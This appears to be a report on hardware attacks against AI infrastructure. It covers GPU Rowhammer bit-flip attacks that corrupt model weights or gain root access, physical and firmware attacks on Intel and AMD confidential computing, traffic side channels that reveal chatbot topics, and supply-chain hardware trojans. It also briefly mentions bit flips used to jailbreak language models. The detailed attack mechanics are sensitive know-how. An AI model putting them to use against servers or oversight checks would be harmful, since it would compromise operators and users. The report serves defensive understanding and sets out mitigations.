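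The same attack didn't seriously damage models that used 32-bit numbers, because none of the eight flips fell on that format's top exponent bit. Lin and colleagues expected to find flips that did if they searched more of the memory.

An operator would quickly notice a model that gets almost everything wrong, so this kind of attack suits sabotage better than secret manipulation. More selective damage may be possible. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites research that used bit flips to jailbreak large language models, or get them to answer requests they should refuse.

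### From a wrong number to control of the server

Three papers in 2026 describe attacks on GPU page tables, a more valuable target than a model's weights. A program on a GPU uses its own numbering for locations in memory, and a page table translates each number into a real location. The page table also keeps programs out of each other's memory, because a program can't reach a location that its table doesn't list.

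Nvidia's GPUs keep these page tables in the same memory as everything else, so Rowhammer can change them. Suppose an entry in the attacker's table points to block 5 of the memory, which is 0101 in binary. If the first bit flips, the entry becomes 1101 and points to block 13, which may belong to someone else. If block 13 holds another part of the attacker's page table, the attacker can edit that part and point its entries anywhere on the card.

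An attacker who can edit the page table can do more than flip particular bits. Much like someone who attacks through a network card, they can read any data on the GPU and write any value to it.

The GPU can also reach the server's main memory by direct memory access (DMA), and a setting in the page table controls whether an entry points there. Two of the papers, *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge*, describe attacks that use this to take over the server. GDDRHammer gave an attacker access to all of the main processor's memory, according to Schneier on Security. Wan lists a similar result in *GeForge*, where a single flip was enough to gain control of the GPU's memory. Both attacks worked only with the server's IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device may reach, turned off.

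GeForge also extended the attack to the RTX 3060, a consumer card. Schneier on Security reports 1,171 bit flips on that card and 202 on the A6000. GPUHammer, GPUBreach and the later GPUThor all come from the University of Toronto, so these two papers are useful confirmation that other groups can produce flips on the same model of card.

GPUBreach gained control of the server even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU lets the GPU write to some areas of main memory because the GPU's driver exchanges data with the card there. The driver relied on this data being correct. Lin and colleagues corrupted it, which made the driver write to places that the GPU itself could not reach. Because the driver runs with the operating system's privileges, this gave the attacker root access, meaning complete administrative control of the machine.

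The team also carried out attacks without leaving the GPU. It read secret keys from an encryption library while another program was using them, and read the weights of a large language model. In another test, it changed one instruction in an Nvidia library that does the arithmetic for many models, which cut accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. Checking the weights would not reveal this attack, because it changed the code, not the weights.

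### Thousands more flips

Until mid-2026, attacks on GPU memory produced few bit flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares the earlier attacks on the A6000 by bit flips per gigabyte. GPUHammer produced 16, GeForge 18, GPUBreach 45 and GDDRHammer 758. The paper's own method produced more than 114,000.

GPUHammer's figures help explain the difference. The A6000 can open rows in one bank about 393,000 times between refreshes. GPUHammer divided these openings equally among the rows meant to cause flips and the decoys, so each row got about 16,000. That is only slightly more than the 12,300 needed to flip the weakest cell, and most cells need more. GPUThor gave far more of the openings to the rows meant to cause flips, up to about 110,000 in all.

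Earlier attacks failed to do this, partly because GPUs often merge repeated requests for the same row into one. GPUThor showed how to avoid the merging, and that the tracker in the memory acts much less often than earlier researchers had assumed.

GPUThor flipped bits on four workstation cards, at projected rates of about 73,000 flips per gigabyte on the RTX A4000, 75,000 on the A4500, 114,000 on the A6000 and 378,000 on the A5000. These projections come from four banks on each card, or between 1% and 2% of its memory, though results were broadly similar across a card's banks. The highest published figure for an ordinary processor's DDR4 memory is about 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

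The paper's headline claim of up to 23,500 times more flips than before compares GPUThor on the A5000 with GPUHammer on the A6000. In fairer comparisons, with both methods run on the same card, GPUThor still found 2,602 times as many flips on the A6000 and 143 times as many on the A5000.

More flips make an attack much faster, because the attacker spends less time looking for one in the right place. With ECC off, gaining control of the A6000's memory took almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's method and just over a minute with GPUThor's.

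### Why error correction isn't enough

When GPUHammer came out in July 2025, Nvidia advised customers to turn on ECC. This was good advice at the time because GPUHammer's bit flips were all isolated, and ECC can repair an isolated flip.

A standard code of this type accepts only certain combinations of bits as valid, and any two valid combinations differ in at least four places. If one bit flips, the original is the only valid combination one bit away, so the card restores it. If two bits flip, the data may be two bits away from several valid combinations, so the card can detect the error but not correct it. If three bits flip, the data may be one bit away from a valid combination other than the original. The card then changes a fourth bit to produce that combination, and the program continues with bad data.

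Whether ECC can repair the damage therefore depends on how many flips fall in the same block of data. Lin and colleagues inferred that Nvidia's cards check blocks of 16 bytes. With ECC off, GPUThor produced more than 188,000 flips on the four cards. Of the affected blocks, 387 had two flips and two had three. ECC would have repaired nearly all of the flips, but an attacker needs only one block that it can't repair.

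The team could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which was in its own laboratory. The other three cards were in the cloud, and the provider didn't offer the option. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* suggests that the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers showed this only on the A6000.

With ECC on, the team caused 94 errors that the A6000 detected but couldn't correct, and one that it wrongly treated as corrected. In that silent error, three bits had flipped and ECC had changed a fourth, as the theory predicts.

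The detected errors are enough to put a card out of service. On these cards, one such error stops every program on the GPU, and someone has to reset the card or restart the server. The attack caused about one such error an hour. Using a measured average recovery time of 18 minutes, Lin and colleagues calculated that the card would be unavailable 22.7% of the time, or about five and a half hours a day. They estimate that the A5000 would have an error every 20 minutes, which would keep it out of service nearly half the time.

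The attack can also make a healthy card look defective. When the card can't correct an error, it replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares. After a ninth uncorrectable error in the same bank, the card reports a failure that qualifies it for replacement under Nvidia's returns policy. The A6000 reached this point within 18 hours. The researchers warn that dishonest owners could use the attack to get free replacements.

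An attacker can also gain control of the server when ECC is on. After detecting an error, the card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs, which can still use the corrupted data during that time. That was long enough to gain root access if the IOMMU was off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in a suitable place for this attack. The silent error was more useful because it let the attacker's program keep running, and it led to root access even with the IOMMU on.

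Turning on both ECC and the IOMMU helped a great deal in this test, leaving the attacker with one usable error, compared with 27 under ECC alone. But the team had searched only about 1% of the card's memory, and a single silent error is too little evidence to estimate how many a full search would find. Finding the usable errors took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes.

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte | ECC | IOMMU | Result |
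|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | Off | Played no part | Ruined models |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 | Off | Off | Control of the server |
| GeForge | A6000, also RTX 3060 | 18 on the A6000 | Off | Off | Control of the server |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | Off | On | Control of the server |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 73,000 to 378,000 | Off | On | Control of the card's memory in about a minute |
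| GPUThor, two flips | A6000 | Not given | On | Off | Control of the server |
| GPUThor, three flips | A6000 | Not given | On | On | Control of the server |

### Who could use it, and on which cards

The attacker must already be able to run code on the GPU. Someone who only sends questions to a chatbot can't choose which rows of memory the GPU opens, so these methods don't work through prompts. But the attacker may be a cloud customer who takes turns with other customers on the same GPU. Code may also reach a company's own server through a malicious software package, as in the LiteLLM attacks, or through a job that a stranger sends to an open Ray cluster. In the last two cases, the intruder may start with an ordinary user's permissions and could use Rowhammer to gain an administrator's.

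To damage another customer's model directly, the attacker also needs the model's weights to be in the same memory bank as rows the attacker can open. Some GPUs can divide their memory so that no two customers share a bank. Lin and colleagues say this separation would prevent the attack on another customer's weights, but they didn't test whether an attacker could get around it.

All the published flips are on cards with GDDR6 memory, but some cards with that memory have shown none. Lin and colleagues found no flips with GPUThor on the A10, a laptop version of the RTX 3080, the newer Ada workstation cards, the L4, the L40 or the RTX 4090. The A10 belongs to the same generation as the four vulnerable cards, so a card's generation and memory type are not enough to tell whether it is safe. The cards without flips may have memory chips with better trackers, or they may need a different method of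 attack.

HBM matters more to AI companies. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a version called HBM2e, and GPUThor found none on an A30, which has HBM2. The A100 result is fairly weak evidence of safety, because the same method found only eight flips on the A6000, where a stronger method later found thousands of times as many. GPUThor used the stronger method on the A30, but tested only one gigabyte of its memory.

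HBM isn't immune to Rowhammer. Researchers with special test equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 row openings, not many more than it takes to flip bits in the A6000's memory. But they worked on the chips directly, while an attacker has to go through a GPU.

Neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor tested HBM3 or HBM3e, the memory in the H100 and later accelerators. Both types have ECC inside the memory chip, which repairs single flips before anyone sees them. That makes an attack harder, but it may also hide a weakness from researchers. Similar protection didn't stop Rowhammer attacks on DDR5, a newer memory for ordinary processors. When Lin and colleagues published GPUBreach, they knew of no successful attack on a server GPU with HBM. A footnote in the paper cites a notice from Nvidia that several generations may be affected, including Hopper, the H100's generation, and its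 successor Blackwell.

There is little sign that criminals or states have used these attacks. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported in 2025 that nobody was actively exploiting the weakness. At that time, attackers could only damage models and had to spend hours finding a bit flip. The 2026 attacks are faster and let attackers do much more. The GPUBreach code is already public, and The Next Web gives 15 November 2026 as the release date for GPUThor's code.

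### What owners of these cards can do

Nvidia updated its advice in August 2026, after the GPUThor team told the company about its findings. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for research, Nvidia advises owners to turn on ECC where the card supports it, and to turn on the IOMMU and check that it works. It recommends data-centre products for those who need more assurance. It also recommends watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each GPU.

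The guidance now says that ECC isn't a complete defence by itself. A driver update won't fully solve the problem either, because the weakness is in the memory chips. Nvidia says a properly configured IOMMU can block or greatly limit the route to the server. GPUBreach got past the IOMMU with ECC off and GPUThor did so with ECC on, so it's safer to assume that an IOMMU only limits that route.

The weakness has no CVE number, so a scanner that looks for those numbers won't report it. Owners have to list their cards and enabled settings themselves. OSG advises its members to start with shared machines and with cards that use GDDR6.

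Many owners leave ECC off, in part because it uses memory and slows programs. On the A6000, it takes up about 6% of the memory, and it slowed the machine-learning programs in GPUHammer's tests by 3% to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Customers should check the setting, and if they can't change it, they may have to ask the provider or choose another card.

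Monitoring can reveal an attack while it is still being prepared. GPUThor causes thousands of flips that ECC repairs, and the card counts them. A healthy card should have few, so a sudden rise is a good reason to stop the program and investigate. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. It also counts a silent error as a successful repair, so it can't show which repair went wrong. Attackers can read the counter too, and GPUThor used it to detect when its flips had succeeded.

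When the A100 and later data-centre GPUs detect an error, they can stop just the affected program, so other customers can keep working. This makes it harder to put a shared GPU out of service, but it doesn't help with errors that go undetected.

The owner of a model can also check the weights while they are in the GPU's memory. Researchers have proposed using checksums, which work like the hash of a file. Recomputing them regularly would expose a changed weight. Even a simple search for weights far outside the normal range would catch a 0.5 that had become 32,768. Neither check would catch GPUBreach's change to the library code, or stop an attacker who controls the server and can alter the check.

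Nvidia could make attacks harder by changing its software. Attackers rely on data being stored in predictable places, so the driver could store it in different places each time a program runs. Memory managers could also wait before giving one program's old memory to another. Lin and colleagues suggest both changes but warn that they could slow programs down or use more memory.

A more lasting solution needs better hardware. One recent design for ordinary memory counts how often each row has been opened, so an attacker can't hide a row among decoys. GPU memory could use the same approach, and stronger ECC could repair several flips at once, though either might make the memory slower or leave less room for data. An update can't add counters to cards already in use, but their owners can reduce the risk by keeping untrusted programs off any GPU that shares a server with a valuable model.

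## Does encrypted computing keep models and prompts secret?

Confidential computing can keep models and prompts secret from an intruder who controls a server's operating system or hypervisor. It protects them much less against someone who can open the server. In 2025, two research groups got past the memory encryption of Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, and in one case less than $50. Encryption also leaves the size and timing of messages visible, which can reveal what a conversation is about.

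### How a server earns the keys

Confidential computing protects data from a server's operator mainly by making the processor encrypt what it sends to the memory modules.

A hospital that wants to run a model on patient records in a rented data centre can rent a confidential virtual machine, which Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. (Intel's older SGX protects a single program.) *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how this works on AMD's chips. A small security processor, on the same piece of silicon as the main processor, generates a random key for the virtual machine. The memory controller uses the key to encrypt everything the machine writes to memory. The hypervisor still controls when the machine runs, but it never has the key, so it can read only encrypted data. The chip also detects attempts to alter that data or swap in an old copy.

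Before the hospital sends any records, it verifies the software that the virtual machine started with, through a process called attestation. The security processor hashes that software and signs the hash with a key derived from secrets set in the chip at the factory. The hospital then checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the hash with the one it expects.

The GPU then has to pass a similar test. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how this happens on Nvidia's H100, much of which Nvidia hasn't documented. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Data passes between them through an area of memory that the host can read, so the sender encrypts it first. The GPU also signs a report with 64 records for measurements of its firmware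 and settings, and the virtual machine compares these measurements with values Nvidia publishes. The newer Blackwell GPUs release their keys only after these checks succeed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

A hospital's key server releases the key to the records only after the machine passes attestation. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system in which a machine that fails attestation doesn't finish starting up, and its disk stays encrypted.

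The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that its successor, the B100, encrypts both. The H100 instead uses a firewall that blocks the host from the protected part of GPU memory and from most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall with about 4.2 million reads, of which 99.78% returned zero and 1,042 returned data. Nvidia hasn't published what the registers that returned data do.

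### Whom it keeps out

The design treats the cloud company's administrators, its hypervisor and its other customers as possible attackers. The hospital still has to trust AMD's chips, firmware and key management, as well as the software it runs itself. If that software has a bug, an attacker can exploit it through an ordinary request. Encryption also can't stop the cloud company from switching the machine off at any time.

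The cloud company usually both operates the hypervisor and owns the hardware. Asad and colleagues explain that users don't have to trust it as the operator, but they do have to trust it as the owner not to attach probes to a running server. An administrator working remotely should therefore learn nothing useful, but one with physical access to the server and the right equipment might learn a great deal.

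### Reading encrypted memory from the outside

The 2025 attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. It gives the attacker access to the signals between the processor and the memory.

These signals are encrypted, but current server processors encrypt deterministically, so writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result. An attacker who knows which values a program is likely to write can therefore build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to real ones. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, did this on servers with DDR4 memory and recovered attestation keys for SGX. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* argues that WireTap made the attack far cheaper but didn't change what researchers knew about SGX's limits.

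The same researchers, Chuang, Seto and colleagues, then attacked newer servers with DDR5 memory in *TEE.fail*. They built their interposer with tweezers, a soldering iron and second-hand parts, and recorded the signals with an outdated logic analyser. The setup cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. It could observe only one memory channel, so the team also changed the server's operating system to place the target data on that channel. The attacker therefore needs administrative control of the server as well as physical access.

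TEE.fail's main target was the key with which an Intel server vouches for its attestation reports. To sign something, the processor picks a secret one-time number, *k*, and works through it a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, it looks up an entry in a small table in memory. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry, watched which ones the processor read back, and so learned *k*. The signature itself consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy the equation

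*s* × *k* = *h* + *r* × *d*

apart from multiples of a known large number. Here *h* is the hash of the message and *d* is the private key. Everything except *k* and *d* is available to the attacker, so anyone who learns *k* can solve for *d*. One signature was enough.

The server was fully up to date by Intel's own checks. With the server's key, the researchers could sign SGX and TDX reports for unprotected software running on any computer. They also took signing keys from an encryption library inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. AMD's latest processors have a feature that hides even the encrypted data from the hypervisor, but a probe on the memory module can still pick up the signals.

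Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, changes the signals instead of just recording them. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor doesn't guard. The Hacker News (2025) reports that on Intel's processors this let the team read and write protected data in readable form. On AMD's, it got around a recent defence that checks for duplicate addresses when the server starts. KU Leuven says the interposer costs less than 50 euros.

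| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Up to $1,000 | Memory slots of a DDR4 server | Attestation keys for Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | Memory slots of a DDR4 server | Data in SGX memory; a way around AMD's start-up check |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Memory slots of a DDR5 server, and its operating system | An Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
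| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | None | Software on an AMD Milan server | The secret behind the chip's attestation keys |
| Fabricked | None | The boot firmware of an AMD server | Protected memory; forged attestation |

The last two attacks may worry cloud customers more, because they need no interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers ran their own code on the security processor of AMD's Milan chips and extracted the secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys. Installing new firmware doesn't replace that secret, so an attacker who has it can still claim, in a signed report, that the chip runs the latest version.

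Fabricked exploits the way AMD servers start. The boot firmware is supposed to lock the settings that route data to memory, but Tom's Hardware reports that malicious firmware can skip this step and leave them unlocked. A cloud company controls the boot firmware, and AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so AMD can't dismiss this attack as it dismisses attacks that use interposers. Researchers developed all five attacks, and none of the accounts describes criminals or states using them.

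### Borrowing a GPU's good name

An attacker can make an unprotected workload pass Nvidia's attestation without forging anything from Nvidia. The TEE.fail researchers didn't extract a key from an Nvidia GPU or read its memory, so the attack defeats Nvidia's protections only in a limited sense. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes it as defeating them along with Intel's and AMD's.

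The researchers used the stolen Intel key to sign a false statement that their own machine was protected, and attached a genuine attestation report from a GPU in a different computer. They tested this on two applications, one of them a front end for a language model. Users would have seen evidence that both the processor and the GPU were confidential, while the work ran without either protection.

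Some systems try to tie the two reports together. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* puts the GPU's report inside the statement that the Intel processor signs. This stops an attacker from swapping the GPU report after signing, but an attacker who holds the Intel key can still sign any combination of reports.

The attacker can also buy a server, extract its key at home and wait for users to send it their data, so they don't need to enter the victim's data centre. This is a serious risk for networks that let anyone contribute a computer, as several cryptocurrency projects do. A customer of a large cloud company is harder to fool, because the attacker would first have to divert the customer's connection to the wrong machine.

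The usual remedy is to check who has the machine. Each processor has a unique identifier, so a cloud company can sign a list of its own processors and customers can refuse all others. Intel and AMD each have a version of this check. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes one that works across manufacturers and adds about five milliseconds to each check. A stolen Intel key doesn't defeat it, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from.

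### "Outside the threat model"

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the interposer attacks on existing processors. Intel says it won't issue a CVE number and that its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps to this position for fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a mitigation for the same reason.

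The manufacturers have a reasonable defense. They published these limits years before the attacks, and Intel has told the TEE.fail team that no update can change how its chips encrypt memory. Stronger encryption also limits how much memory can be protected. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers encrypted the same value differently each time, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. The server version protects up to a terabyte, and large models need the larger capacity.

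Intel recommends a partial fix, a setting on its recent server processors that detects altered memory. The setting helps against Battering RAM's duplicate addresses, but Intel doesn't claim that it stops someone from passively recording signals. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* shows that in December 2025 the company released updates for a different flaw that required physical access, even though it considered the flaw outside its threat model.

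Many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator, which weakens the manufacturers' position. If the operator can defeat confidential computing with a $1,000 device, those customers are still relying on the operator's honesty and physical security. That may be acceptable for a hospital using a reputable cloud company in its own country, but much less so for an organisation whose adversary is the government of the country where the servers are.

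A state that owns the building, or can force its owner to cooperate, has the access that interposer attacks require. Signed lists of processors don't help, because the server is in its listed location. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. A state might also install an interposer before the server is delivered, which ITdaily calls "not inconceivable". Physical attacks therefore belong in the threat model for these adversaries, even if the manufacturer excludes them.

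Reaching the memory of a data-centre GPU is harder. Its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the same package as the processor, with dense wiring and no slot for an interposer, and Gu and colleagues think trying to probe it would probably destroy the chip. But before the weights and prompts reach the GPU, they pass through the virtual machine's memory, which is in ordinary modules.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

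A side channel leaks information through a by-product of computing, such as timing or power use. The attacker doesn't break the encryption and may not need access to the server.

Chatbots usually send their answers a token or a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides the words but barely changes the length of each message, so an observer on the network can record the messages' approximate sizes and the delays between them. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether this information is enough to identify a conversation's topic. They collected traffic from 28 models and trained classifiers to distinguish 100 wordings of a question about the legality of money laundering from more than 11,000 unrelated questions.

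For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations they find with how often the conversations they flag are real targets. A classifier that scores well on a balanced test can still raise mostly false alarms when the topic is rare, so the researchers also estimated the results with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target. For many models, every conversation that the classifier flagged was a real target, though it found only 5% to 20% of the targets. At those rates, someone monitoring a million conversations, with 100 on the topic, would find between 5 and 20 of them with no false alarms.

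These figures are projections from a test on one topic, and each classifier was trained on traffic from the same model it was tested on. Real conversations are also longer and change subject. But an internet provider or a government could keep collecting examples, and could do harm with only a few correct identifications.

OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each message, and Mistral made a similar change. Microsoft says the attack is no longer a practical risk on its own service. The paper also tested sending tokens in batches and inserting fake messages, but no defence removed the leak completely. Confidential computing has no effect on the leak, which occurs after the messages have left the protected machine.

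### Leaks inside and between GPUs

LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that Sorensen and Khlaaf of Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in a GPU's local memory. Programs use this small, fast memory for intermediate results, and some GPUs didn't clear it between programs. The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, an attacker could collect about 181 megabytes while a model with seven billion parameters produced one answer, enough to reconstruct the answer closely.

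The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but the researchers didn't find it on Nvidia's. Qualcomm and Imagination released fixes, and Apple fixed its newer chips but left some older devices exposed. AMD created a mode that clears the memory but left it off by default, so administrators of shared AMD machines should check that it is on.

Clearing memory is also a weak point in the H100's confidential mode, though a smaller one. The GPU accepts commands to erase memory only if they carry a valid signature, but Gu and colleagues found that the signal that the erasure is finished has no such protection, so a malicious host could tamper with it. They also found that the host could see when the driver sent commands to the GPU, and might be able to repeat or reorder them. The time a large transfer took revealed its size. They didn't recover any prompts or weights, and couldn't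 fully check Nvidia's closed CUDA software, which handles most of a model's data.

Programs on different GPUs can also leak information if the GPUs are connected. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023), Dutta and colleagues showed that a program on one GPU in an Nvidia DGX server could disturb the cache of another. By timing its own requests, the program could detect which parts of the cache the other GPU was using. This revealed which application was running and some details of a neural network's design.

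*NVBleed* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, showed that the NVLink connection itself leaks information. When two programs compete for the link, each slows the other down, and counters on the GPU also record the traffic. The researchers used these signals to tell 18 scientific and deep-learning applications apart, scoring up to 97.78% on a measure that balances missed cases against false ones. In a test on Google's cloud, the leak crossed from one virtual machine to another, and the researchers identified which 3D character a program was drawing with a score above 88%.

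A spy might use this to learn that a competitor has started training, or roughly what kind of model it is running. This reveals far less than copying the weights or reading a prompt would. Customers can avoid the problem by renting all the GPUs that share a link, and cloud companies can restrict access to the counters or make the clocks less precise.

The processor beside the GPU has similar leaks. A tool called TDXRay lets a malicious host trace which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses, and SNPeek does much the same for AMD's equivalent. AMD treats such leaks as known and outside its threat model, and advises developers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secret data. Encryption libraries often do this already, but it is harder for a program that handles text, because almost every step depends on what the user wrote.

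### Checking the model that runs

Attestation confirms which firmware and software a machine started with, but it doesn't automatically identify the model. The H100's report covers the GPU's firmware and settings, and AMD's covers the virtual machine's initial contents. If the machine downloads the weights later, both reports look the same whether it loads the right model or an altered one.

The virtual machine can hash the weights and include the result in its signed report, which has a field for user-chosen data. Attestation shows that the expected program computed the hash, so the result is more trustworthy than an ordinary hash check on a server that an intruder may control. But the hash only shows what the file contained when it was checked. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that the main processor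 usually checks the file and then sends the weights to the GPU, so an attacker can change them between the two steps.

Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel, propose hashing a model's weights on the GPU, in the memory from which the model will run. Their method splits the model into pieces, hashes each one and combines the results into a single hash. If a developer changes one layer, the GPU only has to rehash that layer and update the combined hash. The check can run again later to catch changes in memory. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory can't catch a change made through a malicious network card, because it accepts any value that a device writes in the normal way.

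The other advantage is speed. Spoczynski and Melara say that the main processor can take several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model, which is too long to repeat often. They claim that a GPU takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, or under a tenth of a second for the whole model. This looks optimistic, because just reading a gigabyte takes a millisecond at one terabyte a second, the memory speed they give as typical of GPUs, though some GPUs have faster memory. Even if the check took ten times as long as they claim, it could still run every few minutes.

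On current hardware, the Intel design offers the faster check, but the hardware can't prove that nobody tampered with it. That proof depends on TDX Connect, Intel's planned secure channel between a confidential virtual machine and a GPU. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes attesting to the properties of large generative models, already combines TDX with an H100. But it assumes that both work as their makers describe, and TEE.fail has shown how an attacker with a stolen key can forge the Intel attestation.

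Hashing the weights would miss a change to the surrounding code, such as GPUBreach's change to an Nvidia library. An operator can catch such changes by also hashing the libraries and the chat template, and by regularly testing the running model on questions with known answers.

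## Can suppliers and utilities become points of attack?

Suppliers and utilities can both become points of attack. The US National Security Agency has opened network equipment in transit to install implants, and power and cooling failures have shut down many data centres. Nobody has publicly documented a malicious circuit in an AI chip, but the possibility still matters, especially for confidential computing, which depends on the chip being trustworthy.

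### From design to repair

Nvidia designs chips such as the H100, which has about 80 billion transistors, using software from specialist companies and some ready-made circuit blocks. TSMC builds the circuits on silicon wafers over several months, using a set of masks that work like stencils, and mounts the processor and its HBM in one package. Contract manufacturers fit the packages onto boards and the boards into servers. Freight companies deliver the servers, and technicians later replace parts that fail.

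| Stage | What tampering would require | What it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An insider, altered design software or a malicious circuit block | Every chip of that model |
| Fabrication | Access to the masks or the process, and a good understanding of the layout | Every chip made with the altered masks |
| Packaging | An extra or substitute chip that fits a crowded package and passes the electrical tests | A batch, or selected units |
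| Server assembly | An added part on the board, or altered firmware | A batch, or one customer's order |
| Shipping | Some hours alone with the crate, and a way to reseal it | A chosen customer |
| Repair | A job in the repair shop or data centre, or control of the spare parts | Servers that need repair |

Attacks at the early stages reach the most machines, but they require the most skill and give the attacker little choice of victim. A spy who wants one company's model would do better to alter the firmware of a server being shipped to that company. Repairs offer similar access, because a technician may be alone with an open server long enough to attach an interposer like those used in the 2025 attacks on encrypted memory. A broken server can also leave the building with checkpoints still on its drives unless the operator removes or wipes the drives first.

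### Building a hardware trojan

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It usually has a payload, which does the damage, and a trigger, which activates the payload when a rare event occurs. Because the event is rare, the trojan can survive testing. If the trigger responds only to one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second would need more than 500 years to try them all.

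In *Designing and Implementing Malicious Hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues added 1,341 logic gates to a small processor, which they ran on a reprogrammable chip. An attacker could then log in to the machine with full control by sending it a special network message, even though its software had no flaw that a scanner could find.

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes an attack that changes the chemical treatment of some existing transistors without adding any gates, so the wiring still looks normal. In a simulation based on Intel's random-number generator, this cut the number of possible outputs from 2 to the power of 128 to about four billion, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The generator still passed its self-test.

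Yang, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan went further and had a trojan manufactured. *A2* (2016) describes a tiny component that collects a little charge each time a nearby wire switches. Ordinary programs rarely switch the wire often enough, so the charge leaks away. A program written to switch it often enough lets the charge build up, which flips the bit that controls whether a program has the operating system's privileges. The trojan worked on the finished chips, and none of the team's ordinary test programs set it off.

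All of this work used circuits far simpler than an AI accelerator. A trojan that stops a GPU or weakens its encryption keys seems feasible using the same principles. One that makes a language model give false answers about a chosen subject would be much harder to build, because the chip only processes numbers and its designers can't know years ahead which model it will run.

Researchers have also found undocumented functions in real chips. In 2012 Skorobogatov and Woods reported a hidden way to read and reprogram a chip that Actel sold for military and industrial use. Microsemi, which owned Actel, denied having designed a feature that bypassed customers' security. The function may have been left over from factory testing, and it can be hard to tell a leftover testing feature from a deliberate backdoor.

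### Why inspection can't clear every chip

The surest way to find a trojan is to photograph a chip's circuits with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* on four chips with 40 known differences between the silicon and the design files. They found 37 and missed three, all on the most modern chip, which was made with a 28-nanometre process. The method also raised about 500 false alarms. The H100's features are much smaller, and its buyers don't have the design files needed for the comparison.

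Preparing a chip for the microscope usually destroys it, so an inspector can examine only a sample. Whether a sample is enough depends on where the tampering happened. If someone altered a mask, every chip carries the change and one good specimen could expose it. If someone swapped one chip in a thousand, an inspector who destroys 100 has about a 90% chance of missing them all. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the inspector would have to destroy about 3,000 chips, worth $90 million at $30,000 each.

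Buyers have cheaper checks, such as X-raying boards and comparing them with a trusted one, but these are better at finding added parts than altered transistors. An operator can also run some of the same work on chips from two designers and investigate large differences. This wouldn't catch a trojan that only leaks data, and the comparison is less independent if TSMC made both chips.

### Equipment intercepted on its way to the customer

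The best-documented tampering took place during shipping. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA newsletter from 2010, leaked by Edward Snowden. It describes staff diverting shipments of servers and routers to a secret workshop, installing implants, repacking the boxes and sending them on. One implant, in equipment bound for Syria's state telecoms company, connected back to the NSA months later. A photograph shows staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company later sent some orders to decoy addresses to make interception harder.

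The newsletter is strong evidence because the agency wrote it for its own staff. It concerns network equipment, and no comparable document describes anyone doing the same to AI servers. But the method would be easy to apply to them, because an implant in a server's firmware doesn't depend on what the server will run.

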